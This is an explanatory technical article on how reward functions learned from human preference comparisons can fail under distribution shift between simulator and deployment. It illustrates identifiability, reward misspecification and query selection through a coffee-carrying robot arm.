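# Learned reward functions under distribution shift, and choosing preference queries that match deployment

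## What changes between the setting where a reward is learned and the setting where it is used?

In reinforcement learning, software tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but for most everyday tasks nobody knows how to write down a rule for calculating it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of short clips, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. Developers of language models do much the same with two responses to one prompt, and call the fitted function a reward model.

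A learned reward often has to score behaviour that differs from the behaviour people compared to train it. For example, people may compare clips from a simulator, and the reward then scores a real robot in a kitchen. Or they may compare short texts, and the reward then scores long ones. Any such difference between the data used to train a reward and the data it later scores is a distribution shift. A reward that fitted people's answers well can rank behaviour badly after such a shift.

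### A robot with a cup of coffee

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries coffee near people. The arm has seven joints and moves a cup over a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. People might judge the robot in this simulator before it goes to work in a house.

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, including the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, and where the person is sitting. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *dynamics* are the rule, usually probabilistic, by which a state and an action lead to the next state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one trip from the coffee machine to the sofa or, for a language model, a prompt with its response. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. From a given starting point, the policy and the dynamics together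 determine which trajectories occur.

A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory. Four matter in the coffee scene: how upright the cup stays, how high the gripper is above the table, and the horizontal distances to the laptop and to the person. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) has nearly the same list for a real arm, with the refinement that passing in front of someone costs more than passing at their side. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum,

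$$R_w(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

where φ(ξ) adds up the feature values over all the states in the trajectory and w holds one weight per feature. To learn the reward is to learn w. Plenty of rewards do not look like this. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks with no hand-picked features, and many recent robot reward models take in video directly. But the linear version makes it easier to see what goes wrong.

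### From answers to a reward

A *query* is the question put to a person: which of these two trajectories is better? To turn answers into weights one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\xi^A \succ \xi^B) = \frac{\exp R(\xi^A)}{\exp R(\xi^A) + \exp R(\xi^B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[R(\xi^A) - R(\xi^B)\right]\right)}$$

The person picks the better trajectory more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win.

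In a made-up example, uprightness has weight 3 and distance from the person has weight 1. Trajectory A keeps the cup level (0.9) but passes close to the person (0.3), for a reward of 3.0. Trajectory B tilts the cup (0.5) but stays well clear (0.9), for a reward of 2.4. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that the person picks A about 65% of the time. With a difference of 3, it would be about 95%.

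Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(R) = -\sum_{(\xi^A,\, \xi^B,\, y)} \left[\, y \log P(\xi^A \succ \xi^B) + (1-y) \log P(\xi^B \succ \xi^A) \,\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie. If the person above picks A, the loss increases by 0.44. If they pick B, it increases by 1.04 and the fit will shift weight from uprightness towards distance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people misclick at some steady rate however obvious the choice. Merker and colleagues keep a probability distribution over all possible weights rather than a single best w. They update it after each answer, and it also shows which weights are still uncertain.

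*PrefMoE* (2026) still uses the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged, including its treatment of ties. The model in *Robometer* (2026) takes both videos as input and predicts the winner directly, whereas Bradley–Terry scores each video separately. On unfamiliar test data, comparing the videos jointly raised the rank correlation between the model's ordering of trajectories and the reference ordering from 0.325 to 0.655.

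The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change it. This is the mildest case of a wider problem, which is that many rewards can fit the same answers. The loss also sums only over answered pairs, so a trajectory that appeared in no query affects the fit only through what it has in common with trajectories that did.

### Why ask in a simulator at all?

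All this would be simpler if people judged the real robot in the real house, but safety is the first obstacle. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated clips because running arbitrary trajectories on hardware is dangerous, and a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. Measuring how much people mind hot coffee near their face requires showing them a clip of it. Using only safe, real behaviour therefore creates its own problem, and *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that the field already has it, in that robot reward models train mostly on successes and over-reward behaviour that people reject.

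Feedback also takes more time and money to collect for robots than for language models. A language model's output is text, which a company can generate in parallel by the million and a rater can read immediately. A robot's output is a string of motor commands, which mean nothing to a rater until a machine has carried them out in real time. Someone then has to reset the room. Tian and colleagues call this the dominant cost of collecting feedback on robots. Simulators avoid most of it. Current ones run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025).

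Sometimes people learn a reward in a substitute setting because examples there are easier to judge. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that most people can compare two paragraphs more easily than two scientific articles, so one might learn a reward for good writing from paragraphs and hope it carries over to articles.

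### The candidate set, the query distribution and the target distribution

It is easy to talk loosely about "the training data" here and blur things that come apart in practice.

The *candidate set* is every trajectory that a query could show. For the coffee scene, Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories by choosing 5,000 random pairs of start and goal and smoothly distorting each path in ten random ways. Their simulated person answered queries from the 60% set aside for training, which contained 30,000 trajectories and therefore about 450 million possible pairs.

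The *query distribution* is how often each pair appears among the comparisons people answered. Human participants in the same work answered only ten queries per task, out of hundreds of millions of possible pairs, and the software selected the pairs it predicted would be most informative rather than sampling at random. Christiano and colleagues drew their pairs from the policy's current behaviour during training and favoured those on which several copies of the learned reward disagreed, so their query distribution kept changing.

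The *target distribution* is the distribution of trajectories that the reward has to score in deployment. For the cup robot, these are real trips through the house, with the clutter, the dog and the visitors appearing as often as they actually do. Ellis and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from the candidate set. They search for queries among simulator trajectories, but say that the trajectories used to check whether two rewards agree should come from the real robot.

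Whether better queries can fix the mismatch depends on whether the simulator can produce the situations that occur in deployment. Suppose the house has a narrow hallway. If the simulator can produce hallway trips but the queries rarely show them, choosing different queries helps. Importance weighting, which makes the rare relevant answers count for more, might also help. If the simulator has no hallway, no query can show a hallway trip. The best option is then to use a query about something similar, with some trust that the features will let the answer generalize to hallways.

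### What can shift

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into factors:

$$p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

These cover, in order, the state at the start, the sensor readings of it (o), the action, the next state (s′) and the reward. Any of them can differ between the simulator and the house. This breakdown comes from work on policies, but it also applies to learned rewards, with one change described below.

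The dynamics change, so the same command in the same state moves the real arm to a different place than in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues measure this as the average divergence between simulated and real next states, over the states and actions that occur in reality. They list many causes: simulators treat the arm's links as rigid although real links bend and vibrate, simplify friction and contact, and rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load. For the cup robot, a quick turn that looks smooth on the screen makes the real arm shudder and spill coffee. People would dislike the shudder in either setting. This is covariate shift, because the trajectories have changed while people's judgement of any given trajectory has stayed the same.

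Covariate shift can occur even when the physics stays the same, for example when the simulator had one seated person but the robot is used in a house where three people walk about. *Physical AI* (2026) lists this separately as a distribution gap, in which training fails to cover the starting states, objects and tasks that the robot meets, and warns that it is easy to miss.

Feature values can be wrong even when the motion matches the simulation exactly. In the simulator, the software reads the distance to the person directly from the state. In the house, it needs a depth camera, and depth cameras lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces. If someone stands behind a glass door, the camera can miss the glass or the person, putting the distance feature off by half a metre. The reward is then wrong even if the weights are perfect. The problem is worse if the house contains something that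 no feature measures, such as a staircase.

A third source of trouble is policy-induced shift, in which training a policy on the learned reward changes the trajectories that the reward has to score. In the coffee scene, every path runs from a start to a goal, so every clip shows a delivery, and none of the four features measures arrival. A policy trained on the learned reward and free to choose where to go could score very well by holding the cup upright over an empty end of the table and never delivering it. The answers give no evidence against this behaviour, because nobody compared a delivered cup with an undelivered one. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training helps to stop a policy from exploiting such weaknesses, since people then see the new behaviour and can reject it.

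Wibowo and colleagues would not count a policy that changes through learning as a distributional shift. Their action factor covers only changes in how a machine executes a policy, such as lower numerical precision. That is sensible for studying how robust a policy is, but when checking whether a reward still ranks trajectories correctly, it hardly matters whether the new trajectories came from a changed world or a changed policy.

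Finally, the human's answers may differ between the two settings even for the same trajectory, which is no longer covariate shift. For example, a participant might accept a rendered arm passing half a metre from a rendered person, but want a metre when sitting on the sofa with real coffee going past. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work on robots that bathe and dress people, say in *PrioriTouch* that stated preferences can diverge from comfort under actual contact, and that comfort also varies with posture, clothing and fatigue. Showing the participant more simulator clips, however well chosen, would only give a more precise estimate of the half-metre answer.

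Shifts can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. After the change, it starts there 30% of the time, but its camera image is also mirrored, so it observes "left" as often as before and someone monitoring only the observations would detect neither shift.

### Did the reward fail, or the policy?

If a robot spills coffee on a guest, the spill alone doesn't show whether the learned reward or the policy is at fault. The reward may have given that trajectory a high score, in which case the reward is wrong, and the robot may have done exactly what it favoured. Fixing this requires better preference queries or better features. Or the reward may have given the spill a low score, as the guest would, but the policy could not avoid it because it was trained on a simulated arm that never shakes. In that case, the policy needs a better simulator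 or more training on the real arm.

Sim-to-real research mostly studies the second. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy as

$$\left|\, J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \,\right|,$$

where J is the expected total reward of policy π in each environment. The same reward function sits on both sides. If that function is a learned one with a mistake in it, a robot that does the wrong thing identically in both places has a gap of zero.

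Good behaviour in the simulator does not prove that the reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) criticises the common practice of judging a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. A sound reward can look bad because the training failed, and a bad reward can look sound. In the paper's example, an agent can reach three states. The user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the mistake doesn't show. For the cup robot, A is the clear hallway, B is a detour through the empty dining room, and C is a squeeze past somebody's chair with the coffee at head height. If someone leaves a laundry rack in the hallway, the robot picks C, the worst of the three.

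A more direct test skips policy training and compares how the reward and people rank the same recorded real trajectories. Tian and colleagues did this with three recent robot reward models. The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs as people did on picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% on tool use, where guessing would get 50%. In a clip from the researchers' own hardware, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl. All three models scored the clip highly, so training the robot further on those scores would not have corrected the mistake.

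## Why can a reward fit every simulator answer and still be wrong in the real world?

Suppose the coffee robot's reward has two features, the speed of the arm and the tilt of the cup. In the simulator the two always have the same value, because the simulated wrist tips the cup in exact proportion to the arm's speed. The true weights are +1 on speed and −3 on tilt, since people like their coffee quickly but dislike a tilted cup more. With tilt equal to speed, the true reward of any simulated trip is speed − 3 × speed, or −2 × speed. A different reward, with weights of −2 on speed and 0 on tilt, also equals −2 × speed. The two rewards are equal on every trip the simulator can produce, so they result in the same predicted probability for each answer and the same cross-entropy loss.

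The robot then moves to a house where it has a self-levelling cup holder, and tilt is always zero.

| Trip | Speed | Tilt | True reward (1, −3) | Rival reward (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, fast | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Simulator, slow | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| House, fast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| House, slow | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

In the house, the true reward ranks the fast trip above the slow one, but the rival reverses that order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the fast trip about 60% of the time, while the rival predicts 31%. A robot trained on the rival would keep the cup perfectly level but cross the living room very slowly.

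The rival is one of infinitely many weight vectors that fit every simulator answer. An answer depends on the weights only through w · [φ(A) − φ(B)], and in this simulator every difference in features is a multiple of (1, 1). Moving the weights in the direction (1, −1) therefore changes no prediction, and any two weights that sum to −2 fit equally well. Which of them is chosen depends on the fitting procedure. A penalty on large weights, for example, leads to (−1, −1), which is also wrong in the house. A learner that keeps a probability distribution over weights, as Merker and colleagues' does, keeps the whole line of candidates, but the answers don't change their relative probabilities. One comparison between a fast trip with a level cup and a slow trip with a tilted one would help a great deal, but this simulator can't show either trip.

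### What comparisons leave open

A quantity is partially identifiable when even infinite data narrow it down only to a set of values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) derives this set for many kinds of data used to learn rewards. Its rewards are more general than a weighted sum of features, and assign a number R(s, a, s′) to each *transition* (a state, an action and the next state). The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount γ between 0 and 1. For comparisons, the paper's main results assume Bradley–Terry noise and a learner that knows the exact probability of every answer.

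A transition is *possible* if the dynamics give it a probability above zero. It is *reachable* if it also lies on some possible trajectory from an allowed starting state. A *mask* of a set of transitions is a change that can set the reward to any values on that set but leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

Consider first comparisons of *fragments*, which are finite pieces of trajectory that can begin in any state. Theorem 3.8 shows that these determine the reward up to a mask of impossible transitions, so the reward is fixed wherever the simulator can go. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If P is the probability that people prefer the step, then

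$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where β measures how reliably people pick the better option, and equals 1 in the formula used so far. If people pick the step 73% of the time, its reward is about 1.

In practice, raters never see an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of each step doesn't change any comparison. But the constant matters if a trip ends on delivery, because with a large enough positive constant, the robot earns more reward by delaying delivery. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work, so the theorem is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal.

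The speed-and-tilt problem is an example of masking. The simulator's arm can't move fast while keeping the cup level, so the answers don't directly determine the reward for doing so. The linear form restricts the possible rewards because the same two weights must account for every transition. But it still leaves one direction in weight space undetermined, and the reward in the house happens to depend on that direction.

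Comparisons of full trajectories, all beginning in allowed starting states, leave more open. By Theorem 3.9, they determine the reward up to a mask of unreachable transitions and a restricted kind of *potential shaping*. To shape a reward, pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states where a trip ends. Then replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

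Suppose a trip goes from the kitchen to the hallway and ends at the sofa, and γ is 0.9. The hallway has a potential of 2, and the other two places have 0. Entering the hallway adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 2 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the two changes cancel.

In general, shaping changes the return of a full trajectory only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, which is the restriction in Theorem 3.9, every return shifts by the same amount and every comparison stays the same. A fragment that stops in the hallway still has the extra 1.8, so comparing fragments can reveal shaping that comparing whole trips cannot.

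### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity in the reward as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. If the purpose is to find the best policy in the same simulator that supplied the clips, a wrong reward on an impossible or unreachable transition is harmless because the transition never happens. Potential shaping is also harmless, since Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal.

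Masks can do harm once the robot moves from the simulator to the house. If the simulated cup can never spill, rewards of −100 and +100 for a spill both fit every answer. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 1, leaving the cup on the counter is worth 0, and the real robot spills 5% of the time. The average reward for carrying the cup is then 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 if a spill is worth −100, so the robot refuses to deliver coffee. If a spill is worth +100, the average is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95 and the robot delivers, but it gets far more reward for spilling than for succeeding. Potential shaping remains harmless after the move, provided that the shaping term still depends on the next state the robot actually reaches.

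Even without a move from the simulator to the real world, a learned reward can fit every answer and still lead to bad decisions if people always pick the better clip. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. A learned reward of 0, 1 and 1.5 gets every comparison right. Now suppose the robot can choose a sure 1 or a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes. The flip is truly worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should take it, but under the learned reward it is worth only 0.75. Bradley–Terry noise would expose this error, because how often people pick the worse clip depends on how far apart the two clips are in value. Noisy answers can therefore contain more information than perfect ones, but only if the noise has the assumed form.

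Two rewards that produce the same robot behaviour in one kitchen may produce different behaviour in another. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) therefore conclude in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that a learner that keeps several candidate rewards has to include the true one, not merely one that leads to the same behaviour in training. Planning cautiously over many candidates only helps if the true reward, or something close to it, is among them.

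### When only the odds change

The house may contain nothing new and still expose a bad reward, because familiar outcomes happen there with different probabilities. Suppose that in the simulator an attempt to hand over a cup succeeds half the time and ends in a spill half the time. The true rewards are +1 for success and −1 for a spill. A rival reward has them at −9 and +9. Both average 0 in the simulator. In the house the attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and the averages come apart:

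$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true:}\quad & 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8\\
\text{rival:}\quad & 0.9 \times (-9) + 0.1 \times 9 = -7.2
\end{aligned}$$

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It moves reward among the next states while keeping the average for each state and action fixed. In the original environment, this doesn't affect which policy is best, because every policy's expected return stays the same. In the house, it can reverse the robot's choices. Suppose the robot also has a loose grip, which succeeds half the time in the simulator but only 10% of the time in the house. In the house, the true reward averages −0.8 for the loose grip and 0.8 for the firm one. The rival reward averages +7.2 for the loose grip and −7.2 for the firm one, so the robot uses the loose grip and usually drops the coffee.

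Theorem 4.2 generalises the example. Take any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any list of target values, one for each state and action. Then some S′-redistribution of the true reward under the first dynamics has exactly those target values as its averages under the second, wherever the two dynamics differ. For the cup, with x as the reward for success, y for a spill and L as the target value, the theorem only has to solve

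$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0, \qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = L.$$

The solution is x = L/0.8 and y = −L/0.8, and L = −7.2 gives the rival above. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the pair of equations always has a solution.

Skalse and colleagues present this as a problem for learning in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from reality. The result is correct, but it allows rewards of any size, which makes the problem sound worse than it is. If the real success rate were 0.51 instead of 0.9, the rival would need rewards of −360 and +360 to reach an average of −7.2. With rewards confined to between −10 and 10, a change of one percentage point can shift the average by at most 0.2 per step. This can still add up over a long task, but it is far milder than an arbitrary reward. The theorem also shows only that such a rival exists among the rewards that fit. Whether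 a learning algorithm would settle on it depends on the algorithm's other biases, such as a bias toward small weights.

The kind of data matters even more. Theorem 4.2 covers data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, and demonstrations are the main example. An expert choosing between two grips compares their average results, so the choice reveals only averages. The same is true of anything you can compute from the *Q-function*, which gives the expected return after taking a given action in a given state.

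The theorem does not cover comparisons of fragments with Bradley–Terry noise. If people compare a clip of a success with a clip of a spill, they should choose the success 88% of the time under the true reward and almost never under the rival, so a handful of answers eliminates the rival. Comparisons of full trajectories also eliminate it, as long as both outcomes are reachable. This is an advantage of asking people for preferences instead of demonstrations. Preferences collected in the simulator still can't test a reward on transitions that the simulator never produces.

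### Rewards that ignore the next state

One response is to rule out the problematic rewards in advance. In Appendix E of the same paper, Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state and action, R(s, a), or only on the state. This eliminates S′-redistribution, since there are no next-state rewards to redistribute, so the Q-function determines the reward uniquely. Some potential shaping usually remains possible, and in a deterministic environment all of it does, because the state and action together determine the next state.

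But this assumption is false for the cup. With one number for "hand over the cup", the learned reward is the simulator's average of 0, and it stays 0 in the house, where the right value is 0.8. The usual fix is to make the spill part of the state, so that the robot receives the penalty when it reaches a state with coffee on the floor. This works if the learner has data about those extra states. Without such data, restricting the reward amounts to assuming that people don't care about the outcome once the action is fixed (Appendix E).

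Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use rewards that depend only on the state, because they are worried about shaping. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. If turning left in the kitchen leads to the hallway, which has a potential of 2 in the earlier example, a reward written as R(s, a) can absorb the shaping bonus of 1.8 by attaching it to "turn left in the kitchen". In a house where left leads to a cupboard, turning left still earns the bonus, which is no longer shaping and can send the robot into the cupboard.

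Their method, called AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of the current policy, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. Inside the classifier is a score of the form

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The function h is meant to absorb shaping so that g can serve as the reward. Fu and colleagues show that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic. They also prove in Theorem 5.1 that a learned state-only reward that gives optimal behaviour in training does so under every other dynamics. The theorem requires the true reward to be state-only and the training environment to satisfy *decomposability*, which means that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

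Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that this condition isn't enough on some readings. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward because the expert never makes a choice. They add that the environment must either be deterministic or offer at least as many distinct actions as there are possible next states.

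The experiments show both a benefit and a drawback of the restriction. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. A policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward made the robot crawl forward on its hind legs and scored 130.3. A policy that had imitated the expert and was transferred directly scored −58.8 and didn't move the robot forward at all. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward preserved the goal of moving forward but didn't match the true reward. On a standard running task with no change of environment, limiting AIRL to state-only rewards cut its score from 1839.8 to 891.9.

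### Learning from several environments

The other approach is to collect data under more than one set of dynamics, so that a wrong reward that fits one environment fails in another. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a simple case. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. This behavior fits a reward only at x, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at a square y along the way, because passing through y doesn't make the route longer. The experimenter then moves some walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. The agent goes to y, which shows that y has a reward of its own.

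Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards lead to identical behaviour in every environment, for example a reward and the same reward doubled, and no experiment can or needs to tell them apart. Other ambiguities remain only because the experimenter has tried too few environments. If the experimenter can choose any dynamics at all, these can be eliminated quickly:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner. Its choice reveals the better state of each pair. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state of all, and the same procedure in reverse finds the worst.
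2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where that state lies between the two extremes. One environment can contain a gamble for every state at once.

The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments. It assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, that the experimenter sees its entire policy, and that the reward depends only on the state. The paper acknowledges that no laboratory can make a robot jump between arbitrary states, so it also tests mazes in which the experimenter can only move walls. Each new maze was chosen to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible. With a largest reward of 10, the best result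 from a single maze still had an error above 5 on some square.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments because they assume an expert whose mistakes are informative. Their expert is *entropy-regularised*, meaning it gets a bonus for acting randomly, so it takes every action sometimes and better ones more often. Bradley–Terry raters similarly pick the worse clip sometimes. An observer still can't tell from a single environment whether the expert goes to the hallway because it likes hallways or because of what comes afterwards. With 20 states and 5 actions, 100 rewards are unknown. The expert's policy gives only 80 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so 20 values remain free.

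A second environment with the same reward but different dynamics gives 100 equations for 40 unknowns. The unknowns are how good each state is for the expert in each environment. Theorem 2 shows that these equations determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough to rule out other solutions. If they barely differ, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. A different discount can have the same effect as different dynamics, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses that case along with data from three experts.

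The two environments must share a reward of the form R(s, a), and handing over the cup violates this. Its average reward is 0 when the success probability is 0.5 but 0.8 when the probability is 0.9, so R(s, a) differs between the two environments. More environments could also fix this. If a learner somehow knew that the average reward was 0 at a success probability of 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.7, it could solve two equations to recover the rewards of +1 for success and −1 for a spill. An action with ten possible outcomes would need ten sufficiently different environments.

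Later papers study how well a reward learned from finite data transfers to new environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any dynamics, while one expert guarantees transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues choose the environment for the next demonstration from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is linear in known features of the state and action, and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a degree of randomness the learner knows.

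Their Theorem 3.7 splits the loss in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions in weight space that no training environment reveals, like (1, −1) in the speed-and-tilt example, and more data from those environments doesn't reduce it.

In the experiments, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in small random environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments were all about equally different, learning a reward from one of them gave a worst-case loss of 0.18. Cycling through all ten reduced this to 0.03, and choosing them actively made little further difference. When some of the ten were nearly redundant and others unusual, the losses were 0.24 for one environment, 0.20 for cycling and 0.13 for active choice. With a single environment, the learned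 reward did slightly worse than copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer. These environments had only 20 states and 5 actions, and nobody has shown gains of this size on a physical robot.

All of these results on multiple environments concern demonstrations. The benefit is easier to see for preference comparisons, because each additional simulator makes more transitions possible, and the reward stays undetermined only on transitions that are impossible in all of them. If a second simulator gives the coffee robot a self-levelling cup holder, its trips differ only in speed, so their feature differences are multiples of (1, 0). Together with the original (1, 1), these determine both weights and rule out the rival (−2, 0), but someone has to think of simulating the cup holder first.

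## Would unlimited answers from the simulator solve the problem?

Unlimited answers would solve the problem in one case, when the model class contains the true reward and the queries separate that reward from every rival that would rank deployment behaviour differently. The model class is the set of rewards that the fitting procedure can choose from. In this case, the query distribution affects only how many answers the learner needs. If no reward in the class reproduces people's judgements everywhere, which is called misspecification, the query distribution changes which reward the learner ends up with. More answers to the same queries then only make the learner more confident in a wrong reward. If the queries leave out the comparisons that matter, extra answers don't help even when the model class is correct, as with speed and tilt.

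### When the model class contains the true reward

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study ordinary fitting with no correction for the shift. A linear reward with Bradley–Terry answers is a logistic regression on differences in features, which is one of their worked cases. By their Theorem 3.1, given enough data, the extra loss on the target distribution is at most proportional to

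$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of answers, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the query distribution and the target distribution. Fisher information measures how sharply answers distinguish between nearby weights. The bound is small if the queries are informative about the same weights that matter in deployment.

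In the speed-and-tilt example, let p be the share of queries that come from the second simulator, which has the self-levelling cup holder, and suppose every comparison involves the same difference in speed. For a house where the cup is always level, the trace is exactly 1/p. If one query in a hundred shows a level cup, the learner needs about a hundred times as many answers as it would if they all did. At p = 0, the matrix I_S has no inverse and the bound no longer applies.

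Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method using the same answers can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. So if the model class is correct and coverage is adequate, sophisticated corrections offer little improvement.

### When no reward in the class is right

Now suppose people like the robot to move at a moderate speed. The true reward for speed x is 4x − x², which is 0 at a standstill, peaks at 4 when x = 2, and falls back to 0 at x = 4. The learned reward is linear, wx, so the slope w is the only parameter to learn.

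Speeds 0 and 1 have true rewards of 0 and 3. If the queries compare only these two, people choose the faster trip 95% of the time and the fitted slope is +3. Speeds 3 and 4 have true rewards of 3 and 0, so queries about them give a slope of −3. With a mixture, the best slope is the one whose predicted probability equals the overall share of answers that favour the faster trip:

| Queries comparing 0 and 1 | Queries comparing 3 and 4 | Fitted slope |
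|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +3.00 |
| 90% | 10% | +1.83 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −1.83 |
| 0% | 100% | −3.00 |

These are the slopes after infinitely many answers. A robot trained on any positive slope goes as fast as it can, and one trained on a negative slope stands still, so no linear reward makes it choose speed 2.

The learner's uncertainty does not reveal the error. After 10,000 answers from the equal mixture, a learner that keeps a probability distribution over slopes would centre it on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Checking the predictions for each pair separately would still reveal the error, because a slope of 0 predicts 50% for both pairs, while people choose the faster trip 95% of the time in one and 5% in the other. With queries about 0 and 1 only, even this check would not reveal it.

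A misspecified reward can still be good enough for a particular deployment. If the real robot never exceeds speed 2, a slope of +3 ranks every pair of trips correctly. But the learned reward can rank trips incorrectly when the queries come from one part of the curve and the deployment from another.

### The projection theorem

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general rule behind the table. With the prompt or starting situation counted as part of the trajectory, their Theorem 5.2 splits the expected cross-entropy loss of a reward R as follows:

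$$L(R) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(\xi^A,\,\xi^B)\sim Q}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p^*(\xi^A \succ \xi^B)\;\big\|\;P_R(\xi^A \succ \xi^B)\,\big)\Big]$$

- p\* is the actual probability that people prefer trajectory A to trajectory B. It needn't come from any reward.
- P_R is the Bradley–Terry prediction from the reward R.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the prediction misses. For an actual probability p and a predicted probability m, it equals p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m)). It is zero when the two agree and grows quickly when the prediction is confident and wrong.
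- Q is the query distribution, and the expectation averages the misses over it. A pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much.
- C is the part of the loss that comes from randomness in people's answers, which no reward can remove. Z is a positive constant. Neither affects which reward is best.

Minimising the loss therefore finds the reward in the class that is closest to people's actual choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Mathematicians call this a projection. In the speed example, a slope of 0 has a divergence of 0.50 on each pair, while a slope of +3 has a divergence of 0 on the slow pair and 2.72 on the fast one. Under the equal mixture, the average is 0.50 for a slope of 0 and 1.36 for +3, so 0 is better. When 90% of queries are about the slow pair, the averages are 0.50 and 0.27, so +3 is better, and the best slope, 1.83, averages 0.21.

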